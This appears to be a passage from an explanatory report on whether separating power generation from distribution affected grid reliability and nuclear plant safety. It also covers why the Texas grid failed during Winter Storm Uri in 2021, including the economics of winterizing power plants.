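A slightly windier year can hide a large change in how well a company maintains its network. Restructured states are concentrated in the Northeast, the mid-Atlantic and Texas, while much of the Southeast kept integrated utilities, so a few bad hurricane or ice-storm seasons could make either group look less reliable.

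Difference-in-differences compares changes over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between utilities, such as one always having had more trees or fewer underground lines than its neighbour. Differences that grow over time can still distort the comparison. If a city's cables all date from the same building boom, failures may rise quickly once the cables reach a certain age, and trees that were saplings before a reform may reach the wires ten years after it.

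Larsen and colleagues also found that outage time was rising for reasons they could not explain. With major events included, the unexplained increase was 9.5% a year in their preferred model, which had full data for only 46 utilities, and 2.8% a year in their simplest model, which had 115. Neither model includes a variable for who owned the power plants, so the trend is not evidence that restructuring made service worse. The difference between the two figures shows how much an estimate can change with the choice of utilities and control variables.

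Spending is also hard to interpret. Larsen's team expected utilities that spent more on their wires to have better reliability the following year, but found no significant link in their preferred model, possibly because the accounts combine work that may prevent outages, such as replacing old poles, with repairs made after outages. A fall in spending after divestiture could therefore mean that a company neglected its wires or that it had less to repair.

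Other changes also came with restructuring. Many states froze or cut retail prices for a few years while utilities recovered the cost of old power plants. A freeze gives a company a reason to trim fewer trees, whether or not it still owns its power plants. Mergers could have a similar effect. FirstEnergy relaxed its voltage limits around Cleveland after taking over the companies that had set them, and a statistical study might attribute the consequences to Ohio's restructuring rather than to the merger.

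Other policies could make restructuring look better than it was. Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, found that average outage time at 143 distribution companies in Latin America and the Caribbean fell by 40%, and the number of interruptions by 45%, after regulators introduced financial incentives for quality. If a government separated its utilities and introduced such incentives in the same year, someone comparing reliability before and after could attribute the whole improvement to the separation.

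Many of the states that restructured also had unusually high electricity prices beforehand. Utilities there may already have been under pressure to spend less on their wires, and skipped maintenance can take years to affect service. Their reliability might therefore have declined in the years after divestiture even if they had kept their plants. Or they may have had more waste to cut, which would have let them save money without harming service.

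### When better records look like worse service

Part of any change in reported reliability may come from changes in how utilities count outages. Many once relied on phone calls and handwritten logs, then installed outage management systems, software that records which customers have lost power and for how long.

*An Examination of Temporal Trends in Electricity Reliability* (Eto, LaCommare and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect using records from 155 utilities for 2000–2009. After a utility installed or upgraded such a system, its reported outage time was about 14% higher excluding major events (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 25%) and about 29% higher including them. The reported number of interruptions did not change significantly. The most likely explanation is that the old methods missed some of the time customers spent without power.

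Suppose two neighbouring utilities each serve 100,000 customers. Each has 50 faults a year, and each fault cuts off 2,000 customers for 72 minutes. The true SAIFI, the number of interruptions per customer, is (50 × 2,000) ÷ 100,000 = 1, and the true SAIDI, the time without power per customer, is 72 minutes. Both utilities time an outage from the first phone call, which comes 12 minutes after the fault on average, so both report a SAIDI of 60 minutes. Then the first utility sells its power plants and installs automatic outage recording in the same year.

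| Minutes per customer | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| True SAIDI at both utilities | 72 | 72 |
| SAIDI reported by the utility that sold its plants | 60 | 72 |
| SAIDI reported by its neighbour | 60 | 60 |

Difference-in-differences would attribute the extra 12 minutes, an increase of 20%, to the sale, although customers of both companies had the same service as before. Even if the first utility had cut its actual outage time to 66 minutes, its reported figure would have risen by 10%. The error would matter less if utilities had upgraded their record-keeping at random times, but a state commission worried about the effects of restructuring may well demand better records at the same time as the restructuring.

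The recording effect is uncertain. Larsen and colleagues, using more utilities and more detailed weather data, did not find a significant effect. Weather might explain part of the increase in the earlier study, or the later model might have had too few utilities with complete data to detect the effect. The earlier study also found that reported reliability, excluding major events, worsened by roughly 2% a year even after accounting for new recording systems, so better records probably explain only part of that trend.

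Reporting rules create a similar difficulty. For *Tracking the Reliability of the U.S. Electric Power System* (2008), Eto and LaCommare collected figures from 123 utilities through 37 state commissions. Thirty-five commissions required regular reports, but only 21 formally defined a major event, and four of those used the standard engineering definition. One utility could therefore leave a storm out of its ordinary figures while a utility in the next state counted it in full.

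It is unclear how much the definitions bias the results. In the 2012 study by Eto and colleagues, utilities using the engineering standard reported better reliability, but the model could not separate the effect of the standard from other differences between the companies. Better-run companies may have adopted the standard sooner, for example. The 2008 study compared both methods at nine utilities and found no apparent bias.

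### Why rare blackouts defeat ordinary regression

Even with perfect records, there would be too few large blackouts for a reliable comparison. Suppose 20 restructured states and 20 others each face a 2% yearly risk of a severe blackout. Over 20 years, we would expect 20 × 20 × 0.02 = 8 severe blackouts in each group. Now suppose restructuring doubles the risk, and the restructured states have 16 blackouts while the others have 8. If the risks were equal, 24 blackouts would still split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time, so most researchers would call a real doubling of the risk statistically insignificant.

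That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the 24 blackouts as unrelated. The 2003 blackout spread across eight states. If each event in the example affected four states of the same group, the 24 blackouts would amount to six independent events, four in one group and two in the other. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than two-thirds of the time. Adding more states provides little extra evidence when one failure can affect many of them.

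Blackouts also vary greatly in size. Yu and Pollitt cite research on North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 that found very large ones were much more common than engineers had expected. A single one can change the average for decades. In the records that Larsen and colleagues collected, the median SAIDI with major events included was 173 minutes, and the highest was 14,438 minutes, about ten days.

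The Berkeley researchers reduce this problem by analysing the logarithm of SAIDI, so that a rise from 100 to 200 minutes counts the same as one from 5,000 to 10,000. That makes sense for studying typical years. But the second rise adds fifty times as many minutes without power, and people who worry about separation are mainly concerned about disasters of that kind. Because the regression is designed to keep extreme years from dominating, it provides little evidence about such disasters.

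Official lists of large blackouts do not solve the problem either. Fisher, Eto and LaCommare (2012), in *Understanding Bulk Power Reliability*, point out that agencies designed the reports behind these lists for emergency notification, not for measuring trends. Eto and colleagues added in 2019 that reporting had become mandatory partway through the period some researchers had studied. An apparent increase in blackouts could therefore mean that more companies were reporting them.

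### A study that could find an effect

A convincing study would start with individual utilities and the date each gave up its power plants. It would distinguish sales to unrelated buyers from transfers to an affiliate, and record when each utility joined a regional market, merged, came under a price freeze or changed its outage software.

The records would need to begin at least five years before the sale, so that researchers could check whether reliability trends at the utilities that later divested already differed from those at the others. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because the Berkeley data start in 2000, when the sales were well under way. Someone would have to recover older logs from the companies and apply one definition of an interruption throughout.

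The best comparisons would come from places where a state border divides similar networks. Two towns a few miles apart may have the same storms, trees and type of overhead line, but different utilities, one that had to sell its power plants and one that kept them. If outages caused by trees or failed equipment rose only where the utility sold its plants, and only after the sale, separation would be a more plausible cause. If they rose only where the state had also frozen prices, the freeze would be the leading explanation.

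Such a study could detect moderate changes in everyday service. If it measured the effect of divestiture as precisely as Eto and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of new outage software, it would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a 13% change in outage time excluding major events. With major events included, the change would have to be around a third for the same chance of detection. The study could easily miss smaller changes.

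Counting enough blackouts from generation shortages would take decades, so researchers would have to study the events that come before them. Plants break down far more often than regions run out of power, and operators regularly record their spare capacity. A study could compare the failure rates of sold plants and similar plants that utilities kept, during the same cold spell or heat wave. Engineers could then use those rates to simulate how often demand would exceed supply. The result would depend on the simulation's assumptions, especially about how many plants fail at once.

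## Did power plants become less safe or less dependable after they were sold?

Nuclear reactors provide the most direct evidence on whether separation weakens spending on safety. Inspectors record even minor failures at every American reactor, and between the end of 1998 and 2007 traditional utilities gave up only 48 of their 103 reactors, by selling them or moving them to unregulated affiliates. These reactors then earned market prices for their electricity. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, concluded that safety at these reactors improved. The evidence that safety did not get much worse is stronger than the evidence that it improved, and none of it directly measures the risk of a severe accident.

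### Why an owner might pay for safety

Hausman's reasoning, which appears in full in the dissertation *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), starts from the money an owner loses when a reactor stops. The owner chooses how much maintenance to do so as to maximise

(1 − r) × π − r × U − C − s × θ × H

Here r is the chance of an unplanned shutdown, π is the operating profit from a reactor that keeps running, and U is the additional cost of a shutdown, such as repairs. C is the cost of maintenance, including any sales lost while the reactor is off for the work. The chance of an unsafe event is s, the total harm it would do is H, and the owner bears a share θ of that harm. More maintenance raises C but lowers r, s or both.

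The owner bears only a small share of the harm from a nuclear accident because federal law limits liability. As of 2010, an owner had to carry $375 million of private insurance, and after an accident all owners would pay up to about $112 million per reactor into a joint pool. With 104 reactors, the insurance and the pool together came to roughly $12 billion, and the owners were not liable for anything beyond that.

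Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $50 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, or $1.2 million a day. Replacing a worn pump costs $1.4 million, including $200,000 for parts and a day of lost earnings. If the new pump cuts the yearly chance of a ten-day breakdown from 20% to 5%, it saves the owner an average of $1.8 million a year (0.15 × $12 million). The owner therefore has a financial reason to replace the pump, which also makes the reactor safer for its neighbours.

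Suppose another repair costs the same but has no effect on output. It lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by one in 50,000, which is worth $2 million to society. An owner who would bear a tenth of the harm gains only $200,000, so the owner skips the repair. A strict regulator can change this. If there is a 15% chance that inspectors will find the fault and close the reactor for ten days, skipping the repair adds $1.8 million to the owner's expected losses, and the owner does the work.

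Without such a regulator, high electricity prices make the second repair even less attractive. If the reactor earned $100 per megawatt-hour, the day's shutdown would cost $2.4 million, but the owner's benefit would still be $200,000.

A regulated utility loses less from a breakdown, because it can usually charge customers for replacement power. But it can usually charge them for maintenance too, so Hausman argues that we cannot predict from theory alone which kind of owner will take more care.

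### Incidents before and after divestiture

Hausman used records from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, to count initiating events and escalated enforcement actions. Initiating events are unplanned shutdowns and other sudden changes in power. Escalated enforcement actions are the NRC's notices, fines and orders for the more serious breaches of its rules. Hausman also counted fires and measured workers' exposure to radiation. Most of this would be hard for owners to hide. For instance, the grid's meters show when a reactor stops.

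The study uses difference-in-differences, controlling for each reactor's usual level of incidents and for national changes from year to year. The estimated effects of divestiture are below, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from Hausman's standard errors.

| | Yearly average per reactor | Change in number | Change for a given output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | 0.86 | −17% (−36% to +6%) | −28% (−44% to −9%) |
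| Fires | 0.07 | −46% (−77% to +25%) | −54% (−80% to +10%) |
| Escalated enforcement actions | 0.44 | −35% (−60% to +6%) | −42% (−67% to −1%) |

Workers' total exposure to radiation fell by 25% and their average exposure by 18%, but both margins of error include increases.

The last column adjusts for divested reactors running more. Suppose a reactor has one incident a year while producing 70% of its potential output, and still has one a year at 90%. Its incidents per unit of output have fallen by 22%, but its neighbours face as many incidents as before. The change in the number of incidents should matter more to them, and every interval for that change includes zero. For initiating events and enforcement actions, though, an increase of more than about 6% is unlikely.

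Reactors that utilities later divested and those they kept had similar safety records in 1996–1998, before any changed hands. But enforcement actions were becoming more frequent in the divested group, so part of the later fall in these actions may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. Newer reactors had about a third fewer initiating events after divestiture, while the number at older reactors hardly changed.

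Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and it was consistently insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a published *Comment* (2019). An improvement that depends so heavily on two years is weak evidence that separate owners are more careful, but the corrected analysis does not show that safety declined.

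### More output from the same reactors

The evidence on output is stronger. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram 2011; journal version 2012) links divestiture and the industry's consolidation to a gain of about 10% in operating performance, mostly from fewer and shorter outages. At typical wholesale prices, a 2,000-megawatt plant earned $120,000 for each additional hour it ran, almost all of it profit.

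Some of the gain could have been a recovery from a bad period. In 1996–1998, the reactors that utilities later gave up produced 70% of their potential output, compared with 82% at the others, mainly because a few had very long outages. But Davis and Wolfram used forty years of monthly records, so three bad years should not explain the whole result. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, also found a gain after adding more years of data.

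Divestiture also moved reactors to companies that specialised in running them. Most utilities had owned only one or two reactors, but by 2011 three companies controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A large owner can share skills between plants. Entergy, for example, once flew a specialist and his equipment from one of its reactors to another to fix a generator.

Davis and Wolfram nevertheless found that consolidation explained very little of the gain when they compared companies with different numbers of reactors. Hausman also generally found no effect of company size on safety. But the number of reactors is a crude measure of experience, and the buyers may have been better managers than the sellers, whatever their size. Neither study can fully separate the effect of a new owner from the effect of market prices.

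The Diablo Canyon plant in California suggests that how a plant's owner is paid may matter more than who the owner is. Pacific Gas and Electric kept the plant, but from 1988 it received a fixed rate for every kilowatt-hour the plant produced, and output rose substantially. So an integrated utility can have much the same incentive as a merchant generator if its income depends on output. This is only one plant, though, and incentive schemes in other states had mixed results.

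The effect of divestiture has varied by country. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied nearly all the world's reactors and found large improvements after restructuring in the US and Canada, but modest ones or none in other countries. Benson hypothesizes that owners run reactors better when they keep the additional revenue. Some reforms did not change who kept that revenue. South Korea, for example, put its reactors in a separate company in 2001, but the national utility still owns that company outright.

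France's record is a reason not to credit either structure too quickly. Its reactors were once more reliable than American ones, which researchers in 1993 partly attributed to a single national company that could pass lessons between sites. Between 2009 and 2018, however, French reactors were available 73% of the time and American reactors 92%. Divestiture cannot be the only reason for this reversal, because about half of the American reactors stayed with their utilities.

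### Regulators and rival owners as inspectors

The NRC still regulated reactors after they were sold. It had about 4,000 employees in 2012 and could shut down an unsafe plant. Hausman stresses that the results depend on this power and might not hold if safety rules became less strict. If the NRC could not shut plants down, an owner could keep selling electricity from a reactor with a dangerous fault, as long as the fault did not stop production.

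Reactors also had a second set of inspectors, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reactor owners founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. INPO also spreads good practice among plants. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, credit INPO with much of the industry's later improvement.

Taylor and Wolak argue that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked because all nuclear plant owners faced the same threat. Other kinds of plant can supply electricity, so one bad accident could lead governments to close every reactor. The head of the utility Detroit Edison told other executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". An owner therefore had a financial reason to push a careless competitor to improve. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which governments consider too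 important to close.

Taylor and Wolak argue that utilities also avoided excessive risk because regulated revenue limited what they could gain from it. Divestiture removed that limit, so a merchant generator can earn far more than usual by postponing a repair and keeping a plant running during a price spike. Taylor and Wolak warn that safety regulation may need to change to deal with such conflicts between profit and safety. Competition might also make owners less willing to share methods that save money, though the threat of an industry-wide shutdown gives them a reason to keep sharing safety lessons.

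INPO also makes Hausman's estimates harder to interpret. If it passed on the new owners' better methods to utilities, safety would also have improved at the reactors that utilities kept, and comparing the two groups would understate the benefit of divestiture. But if INPO and the NRC stopped the worst new owners from neglecting safety, the estimates do not show what divestiture would have done without that oversight.

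### What incident counts can miss

Severe reactor accidents, as with large blackouts, are too rare for a direct comparison to show whether divestiture changed the risk. If each reactor had a one-in-10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the expected number at 48 reactors over ten years would be 48 × 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.048. If divestiture doubled the risk, the expected number would be 0.096, and the most likely outcome would still be no accident.

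Small incidents are a useful measure of severe-accident risk only if they become more common as that risk rises. That is plausible for equipment whose failure can both stop a reactor and damage it. It is less certain for site security or the storage of used fuel, because neglecting them may not reduce output. An owner who is close to retiring a reactor also has less incentive to maintain it, because few future sales depend on it.

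Owners who lose money from every shutdown might also hide problems. Hausman checked whether plants withheld information from the NRC or punished workers who raised safety concerns. Both violations became less frequent after divestiture, but they are so rare that the 95% confidence interval for withholding information includes a sixfold increase.

Another danger comes from the grid. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and its cooling systems normally run on power from outside the plant. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside supply, a tsunami destroyed the emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted. After divestiture, a reactor's owner depends on other companies for that outside power. In 1998, the NRC's *Information Notice No. 98-07* reported that some reactor operators had not updated their studies of grid stability as the power system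 changed.

Tsai's *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety* examines grid faults between 1990 and 2011 that shut down reactors or cut off their outside power. The risk of such faults rose significantly where a regional operator had taken over the grid. Tsai attributes most of the increase to unexpected disturbances caused by the new way of running the grid, rather than to equipment failures or human error. This points to poor coordination and doesn't support the fear that companies cut back on maintenance.

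The 2003 blackout may explain part of Tsai's result, because it began at an integrated utility but could have affected many reactors in restructured states. The NRC found that reactors lost outside power less often in 1997–2001 than in 1985–1996. But frequency is only part of the danger, because a long loss of power strains a reactor's backup supply much more than a short one does.

### Smaller fossil-fuel plants

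The findings on reactors may not apply to plants that run only when demand is high. A reactor earns money almost every hour, so its owner always has a reason to keep it working. A rarely used gas turbine may earn nothing for most of the year.

In *Gold-Plate or Glint*, Yozwiak (2025) followed 800 coal, oil and gas plants from 1990 to 2010, of which utilities divested 273. After divestiture, a plant's capacity was on average 9.1%, or 47 megawatts, smaller than it would have been under regulation. The difference was 3.5% for plants that had probably run almost constantly, 13.5% for those that had probably run part of the time, and 12.4% for those that had probably served peak demand.

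Yozwiak interprets the divested plants' lower investment as greater efficiency. These plants used fuel just as efficiently and produced as much while running. They ran for fewer hours, but they probably lost less revenue than the roughly $25 billion they avoided investing. Regulated plants also made their additions under the conditions in which cost-of-service regulation is most likely to encourage overbuilding.

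Lost revenue doesn't fully measure what a reserve is worth, though, because price caps limit what a plant earns in a shortage. The reduction across the 273 plants totals about 12,800 megawatts (273 × 47), which might be worth little in most years but a great deal in a severe shortage.

New plants nearby do not seem to have filled the gap, because Yozwiak found that construction rates were similar around divested and regulated plants. The reduction could still have been harmless if a region already had more capacity than it needed. To find out, researchers would have to compare each region's spare capacity with its demand in extreme conditions, allowing for plants that fail then, as gas plants can in very cold weather.

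## Why did Texas lose power in 2021, and did integrated neighbours do better?

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri hit both merchant generators and integrated utilities in the same week. Most plants on the Texas grid sold power at market prices, which reached $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and the state did little to make their owners protect them from cold. In neighbouring states, integrated utilities owned most of the plants. Many plants failed under both arrangements, but the blackouts in Texas were far larger and longer.

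The blackouts hit more than 4.5 million Texans, and the longest lasted four days. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) counts at least 210 deaths, from causes including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning, and EBSCO's *2021 Texas power crisis* counts at least 246. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the state's economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. UT Austin Energy Institute's *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* puts property damage alone at more than $195 billion.

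### How close the grid came to collapse

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves about 90% of the state's electricity demand. On the evening of Sunday 14 February, demand on that grid reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. At about 10 pm, power plants began to fail faster than the operators could replace their output.

The grid runs at 60 hertz, and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Early on Monday, the operators ordered repeated rounds of load shedding to restore the frequency.

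| Time, 15 February | Frequency (hertz) | Total load shedding ordered (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 am | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 am | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 am | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 am | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 2:02 am | above 60 | 10,500 |

Texas rules let a plant disconnect itself once the grid's frequency has stayed at or below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes. In 2021, the frequency stayed below that level for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 more megawatts of capacity would have disconnected, possibly blacking out the whole Texas grid.

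Load shedding peaked at 20,000 megawatts that evening and lasted nearly three days. The wires companies were supposed to rotate the cuts so that no neighbourhood went without power for long. But they had to keep hospitals and other critical customers connected, and to reserve circuits carrying at least a quarter of demand for automatic cuts in case the frequency fell again. That left too few circuits to rotate, and the companies eventually had to use some of the reserved ones.

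### What failed

For more than two days, ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of the capacity it would normally expect. Across Texas and its neighbours, FERC and NERC counted 4,124 occasions on which a generating unit failed, failed to start or had to cut its output. Frozen equipment caused 44% of them, and fuel problems, nearly all involving natural gas, caused 31%. Mechanical or electrical faults, which also became more common as temperatures fell, caused another 21%.

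Gas plants accounted for the largest share of the lost capacity. Wind turbines failed earlier, because ice formed on their blades several days before the worst cold, but the raw totals overstate their effect. Gruber, Gauster and colleagues (2021), in *Profitability and investment risk of Texan power system winterization*, note that 13,000 megawatts of wind capacity were out on 13 February. Those turbines would have produced only about 3,300 megawatts in that day's winds.

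Many of the failures began with small parts. Power plants measure pressure and water levels through thin tubes called sensing lines, which often contain water. If the water freezes, the control system receives a false reading and may shut the plant down. At one 899-megawatt gas unit in a neighbouring region, six inches of uninsulated, unheated tubing led to a loss of 238 megawatts and later to a full outage. FERC and NERC conclude that protecting sensing lines, instruments and turbine blades could have prevented about two-thirds of the capacity losses from freezing in Texas.

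### Gas wells without power, power plants without gas

Gas wells also produce water, which can freeze and block them. Icy roads kept crews from reaching wells to remove fluids or make repairs. Gas production in Texas hit its lowest point on 17 February, 70% below its January average, while households needed more gas for heating.

Power plants were poorly placed to compete for the remaining gas. Many had bought gas or pipeline space under "non-firm" contracts, which are cheaper because the supplier can interrupt deliveries. Only 29% of the gas units with fuel problems had firm contracts for both gas and pipeline space. Even a firm contract did not guarantee delivery if the wells had stopped producing.

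Load shedding then cut power to some of the equipment that produced the plants' fuel. Wells and processing sites need electricity for pumps and controls, but most of those the investigators surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers that wires companies avoid cutting off. The state's application form may have discouraged gas producers from asking for protection, because it excluded "field services". ERCOT decided how much demand to cut but not which customers to disconnect, and it did not foresee the effect on gas supply.

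This loop made the crisis worse but did not start it. Freezing weather and its direct effects caused 58% of the fall in gas production. Loss of power caused between a fifth and a quarter, and part of that came from storm damage to power lines. Of the gas units that had fuel trouble during the storm, 60% first had it before load shedding began.

Common ownership of power plants and wires might have helped with the lists of gas sites to protect from load shedding, since a company has a reason to keep power flowing to the wells that supply its own plants. The neighbouring regions provide little support for this, because some wires operators there had protected gas sites and others had not. Integrated electric utilities also seldom own the wells, so the gas and electricity industries would have remained separate.

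### Advice that nobody had to follow

Texas had also cut off customers in a freeze in December 1989, when integrated utilities still owned its plants. The state's utility commission afterwards recommended better protection against cold. In February 2011 another freeze disabled 14,702 megawatts of capacity in ERCOT, which shed load for more than seven hours.

The federal inquiry into the 2011 freeze described almost exactly what would go wrong ten years later. It recommended that plant owners:

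- inspect the insulation and electric heating on exposed pipes, and put up wind breaks
- train staff every year for winter conditions
- find out the lowest temperature at which each existing plant could run
- consider designing new plants for the lowest temperature ever recorded in the nearest city

It also advised wires companies to review which gas facilities needed protection from load shedding. All of this was voluntary. Over 40% of the plant owners and operators questioned in ERCOT and the neighbouring MISO South region told FERC and NERC that they had not adopted specific recommendations from 2011 or from later industry guidance.

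Owners' paperwork was also a poor guide to whether their plants could withstand the cold. About 82% of the companies that had sent ERCOT a declaration of winter readiness had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing. Across the whole storm area, 81% of freezing failures happened when it was warmer than the minimum temperature the owner said the unit was designed for. So some owners who believed they had paid for enough protection were wrong.

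### Did winter protection pay?

A merchant generator whose plant kept running could have earned an enormous amount. Consider a 500-megawatt gas plant that would fail in any freeze like that of 2021. In the simulation by Gruber and colleagues, the shortage lasted 106 hours. A plant that ran throughout at the maximum price would have taken in

500 × 106 × $9,000 = $477 million

before paying for fuel. The same researchers estimate that protecting gas plants and their fuel supply costs about $450 million per 1,000 megawatts, so $225 million for this plant. If p is the yearly chance of such a freeze and i is the rate at which the owner discounts future income, the expected revenue over thirty years is worth

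p × $477 million × [1 − (1 + i)⁻³⁰] ÷ i

| Average interval between freezes | Discount rate | Expected revenue | Gain after paying for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | $733 million | +$508 million |
| 10 years | 10% | $450 million | +$225 million |
| 30 years | 5% | $244 million | +$19 million |
| 30 years | 10% | $150 million | −$75 million |

An owner who expects a freeze every ten years should protect the plant, but one who expects a freeze every thirty years would barely profit from doing so at the lower discount rate and would lose money at the higher one. Before 2021, the thirty-year estimate may have seemed reasonable because Texas had not had a comparable freeze since 1989.

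Customers would have gained from protection in all four cases. Gruber and colleagues put the social cost of the blackouts at about $87,000 for each megawatt-hour customers went without. At that value, keeping this plant running would be worth $4.6 billion in a single freeze, or about $1.4 billion in expected value even in the table's last row. Part of the damage would have happened without a blackout, so the true figure is probably lower, but protection would still be worthwhile unless the figure were less than a sixth as large. The $9,000 price was high enough to reward many owners, but customers still bore most of the reliability externality.

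The full study simulated the 2021 power system under the weather of 1950–2021 and found nine severe shortages. At a 5% discount rate, protecting the first 1,000 megawatts of gas capacity would earn an expected $1.06 billion over thirty years. Protecting the fourteenth 1,000 megawatts would earn only $0.52 billion, because shortages shrink as more plants are protected. Protecting gas plants would pay for itself up to about 15,000 megawatts at the 5% rate and 7,000 at 10%. Excluding the 2021 storm from the data lowers the 5% figure only to 13,000. Protecting coal plants and wind turbines would cost less and pay for itself at either rate.

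These results depend on some generous assumptions. The model's rules for when plants fail are based almost entirely on the 2021 storm, so its estimates for 1983 or 1989 are uncertain. The model also assumes that owners had fixed the price of their gas in advance, but gas became very expensive during the freeze. Most of the protected gas plants also depend on protected wells or new gas storage, and a plant owner cannot insulate wells that belong to someone else. Protecting only the plant would cost less, but the plant might still run out of fuel.

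### Why owners held back

An investment that pays on average can still lose money for a particular company. If freezes come every thirty years on average, there is a 36% chance of none in the next thirty, in which case the owner in the example would lose the whole $225 million. In the study's simulations, protecting the first 1,000 megawatts of gas capacity lost money in 16% of cases, and protecting the tenth 1,000 megawatts lost money in 36%. Gruber, Gauster and colleagues write in *Winterizing power plants pays off for risk-neutral investors in Texas* (2022) that risk aversion can cause under-investment even where protection pays on average.

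Long-term contracts could have changed that calculation. An owner who had promised to deliver all 500 megawatts at a fixed price for thirty years would have to buy $477 million of replacement power if the plant failed for 106 hours. Protection would have the same average value as before, but it would now prevent a ruinous loss instead of producing an occasional windfall, so it would serve a cautious owner as insurance.

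Few buyers have a reason to sign such a contract. A household can switch retailers long before the next freeze, and a retailer that has bought too little power can go bankrupt. The customers who would suffer most in a blackout have no practical way to pay a generator to prepare for it. Jacob Mays and co-authors, writing about Texas after the storm, called the general problem incomplete risk trading. California had a related problem, but its lack of contracts rewarded companies for withholding power, whereas the lack in Texas left companies with too little reason to prepare for rare events.

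Companies that owned several plants had a further reason to hesitate, because protecting one plant could lower the price the others earned in a shortage. Gruber and colleagues consider this less important, since the Texas market was not dominated by a few companies. An owner who expected to close an old plant in five years also had less reason to protect it, because they could not count on thirty years of revenue.

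### Do generators owe customers a duty?

Plant owners might have spent more on protection if customers could hold them liable when a plant failed. Thousands of Texans sued the generators for negligence after the storm, but in December 2023 a Houston appeals court ruled in *In re Luminant* that Texas law did not recognise a duty on wholesale generators to keep retail customers supplied. The court reasoned that restructuring had separated generators from retail customers, so there was no longer a direct relationship from which such a duty might arise.

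The ruling makes it hard to close the gap between the generator's loss and the customers' loss in court. But customers might not have recovered their losses from an integrated utility either, because utilities' regulated terms of service commonly limit what they owe for an interruption. Customers also sued the wires companies in Texas, which still have regulated terms. In June 2025, in *In re Oncor*, the Texas Supreme Court rejected the customers' nuisance claims but let the customers try again to show gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

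### The same storm in integrated territory

The same storm hit two regions next to ERCOT. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs from northern Texas to North Dakota. MISO South, the southern part of the Midcontinent ISO, covers much of Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and part of eastern Texas. Both regions belong to organised wholesale markets, but integrated utilities own most of their power plants.

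The figures below come from FERC and NERC, converted to shares of each region's capacity or peak demand. Capacity losses are measured at each region's worst moment.

| | ERCOT | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned losses added since 8 February (share of capacity) | 29% | 17% | 34% |
| Out because of freezing (share of capacity) | 24% | 13% | 20% |
| Out because of fuel problems (share of capacity) | 4% | 10% | 9% |
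| Units with no winter plan | 7% | 15% | 4% |
| Largest load shed (share of peak demand) | 26% | 6% | 5% |

MISO South is the better match for Texas because both have warm climates and many plants with outdoor boilers and turbines. Its plants failed at a slightly higher rate than those in Texas. Wind turbines made up a quarter of ERCOT's capacity, but MISO South had none, so ice on turbine blades cannot explain its losses.

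SPP's plants did better, but many of them are in places such as North Dakota, where owners enclose plants in heated buildings because they would otherwise freeze every winter. Most of the capacity SPP lost was in the parts of the region nearest Texas. SPP also had the largest share of units with no winter plan, which is evidence against the idea that integrated utilities prepare more carefully.

These comparisons do not adjust for each plant's age, design or local temperature. Ownership also varies within regions. Austin and San Antonio, for example, have city-owned utilities that still combine generation with local wires. The regional totals show no sign of a large difference between owners, but a study that matched similar plants in equally cold places could still find some difference.

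Imports explain much more of the difference in blackouts. At one point, MISO and SPP were importing nearly 13,000 megawatts from regions to the east, where the weather was milder. ERCOT could import at most 1,220 megawatts, less than 2% of its peak demand. Texas had kept its grid separate for decades before restructuring, largely to avoid federal regulation, so selling power plants did not cause its isolation.

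SPP depended on its links to neighbouring grids. On Monday morning it was importing 6,457 megawatts, about 15% of its peak demand that day. When crowded transmission lines forced MISO to reduce those imports, SPP had to cut off customers, and it reconnected them once the imports returned. Its load shedding lasted a little over four hours in total. In MISO South, the shortage of generation led to less than three hours of cuts, but overloaded lines kept some customers in eastern Texas disconnected for most of Monday.

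Without imports, SPP might have had to cut around 15% of its demand, still well below the 26% in Texas. So isolation was probably not the only reason Texas did worse. Stronger links would not have solved everything either, because SPP and MISO would probably have received less if Texas had been able to import more, as FERC and NERC point out.

### Rules since 2021, and later freezes

Texas turned much of the old advice into law. Senate Bill 3, signed in June 2021, requires plant owners to prepare for weather emergencies and submit to inspections. If a plant fails repeatedly, its owner has to pay for an independent assessment, and the state can order the owner to carry out the assessment's recommendations. The law covers merchant generators, city utilities and customer-owned cooperatives.

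The utility commission's first detailed rule gave owners until 1 December 2021 to install wind breaks, enclose vulnerable sensors and repair insulation. They also had to use their best efforts to fix whatever had failed the previous winter, and to test their freeze protection every month from November to March. Federal regulators approved a separate requirement for winter plans in August 2021, two years after an inquiry into a 2018 freeze had recommended mandatory standards. The requirement took effect in April 2023.

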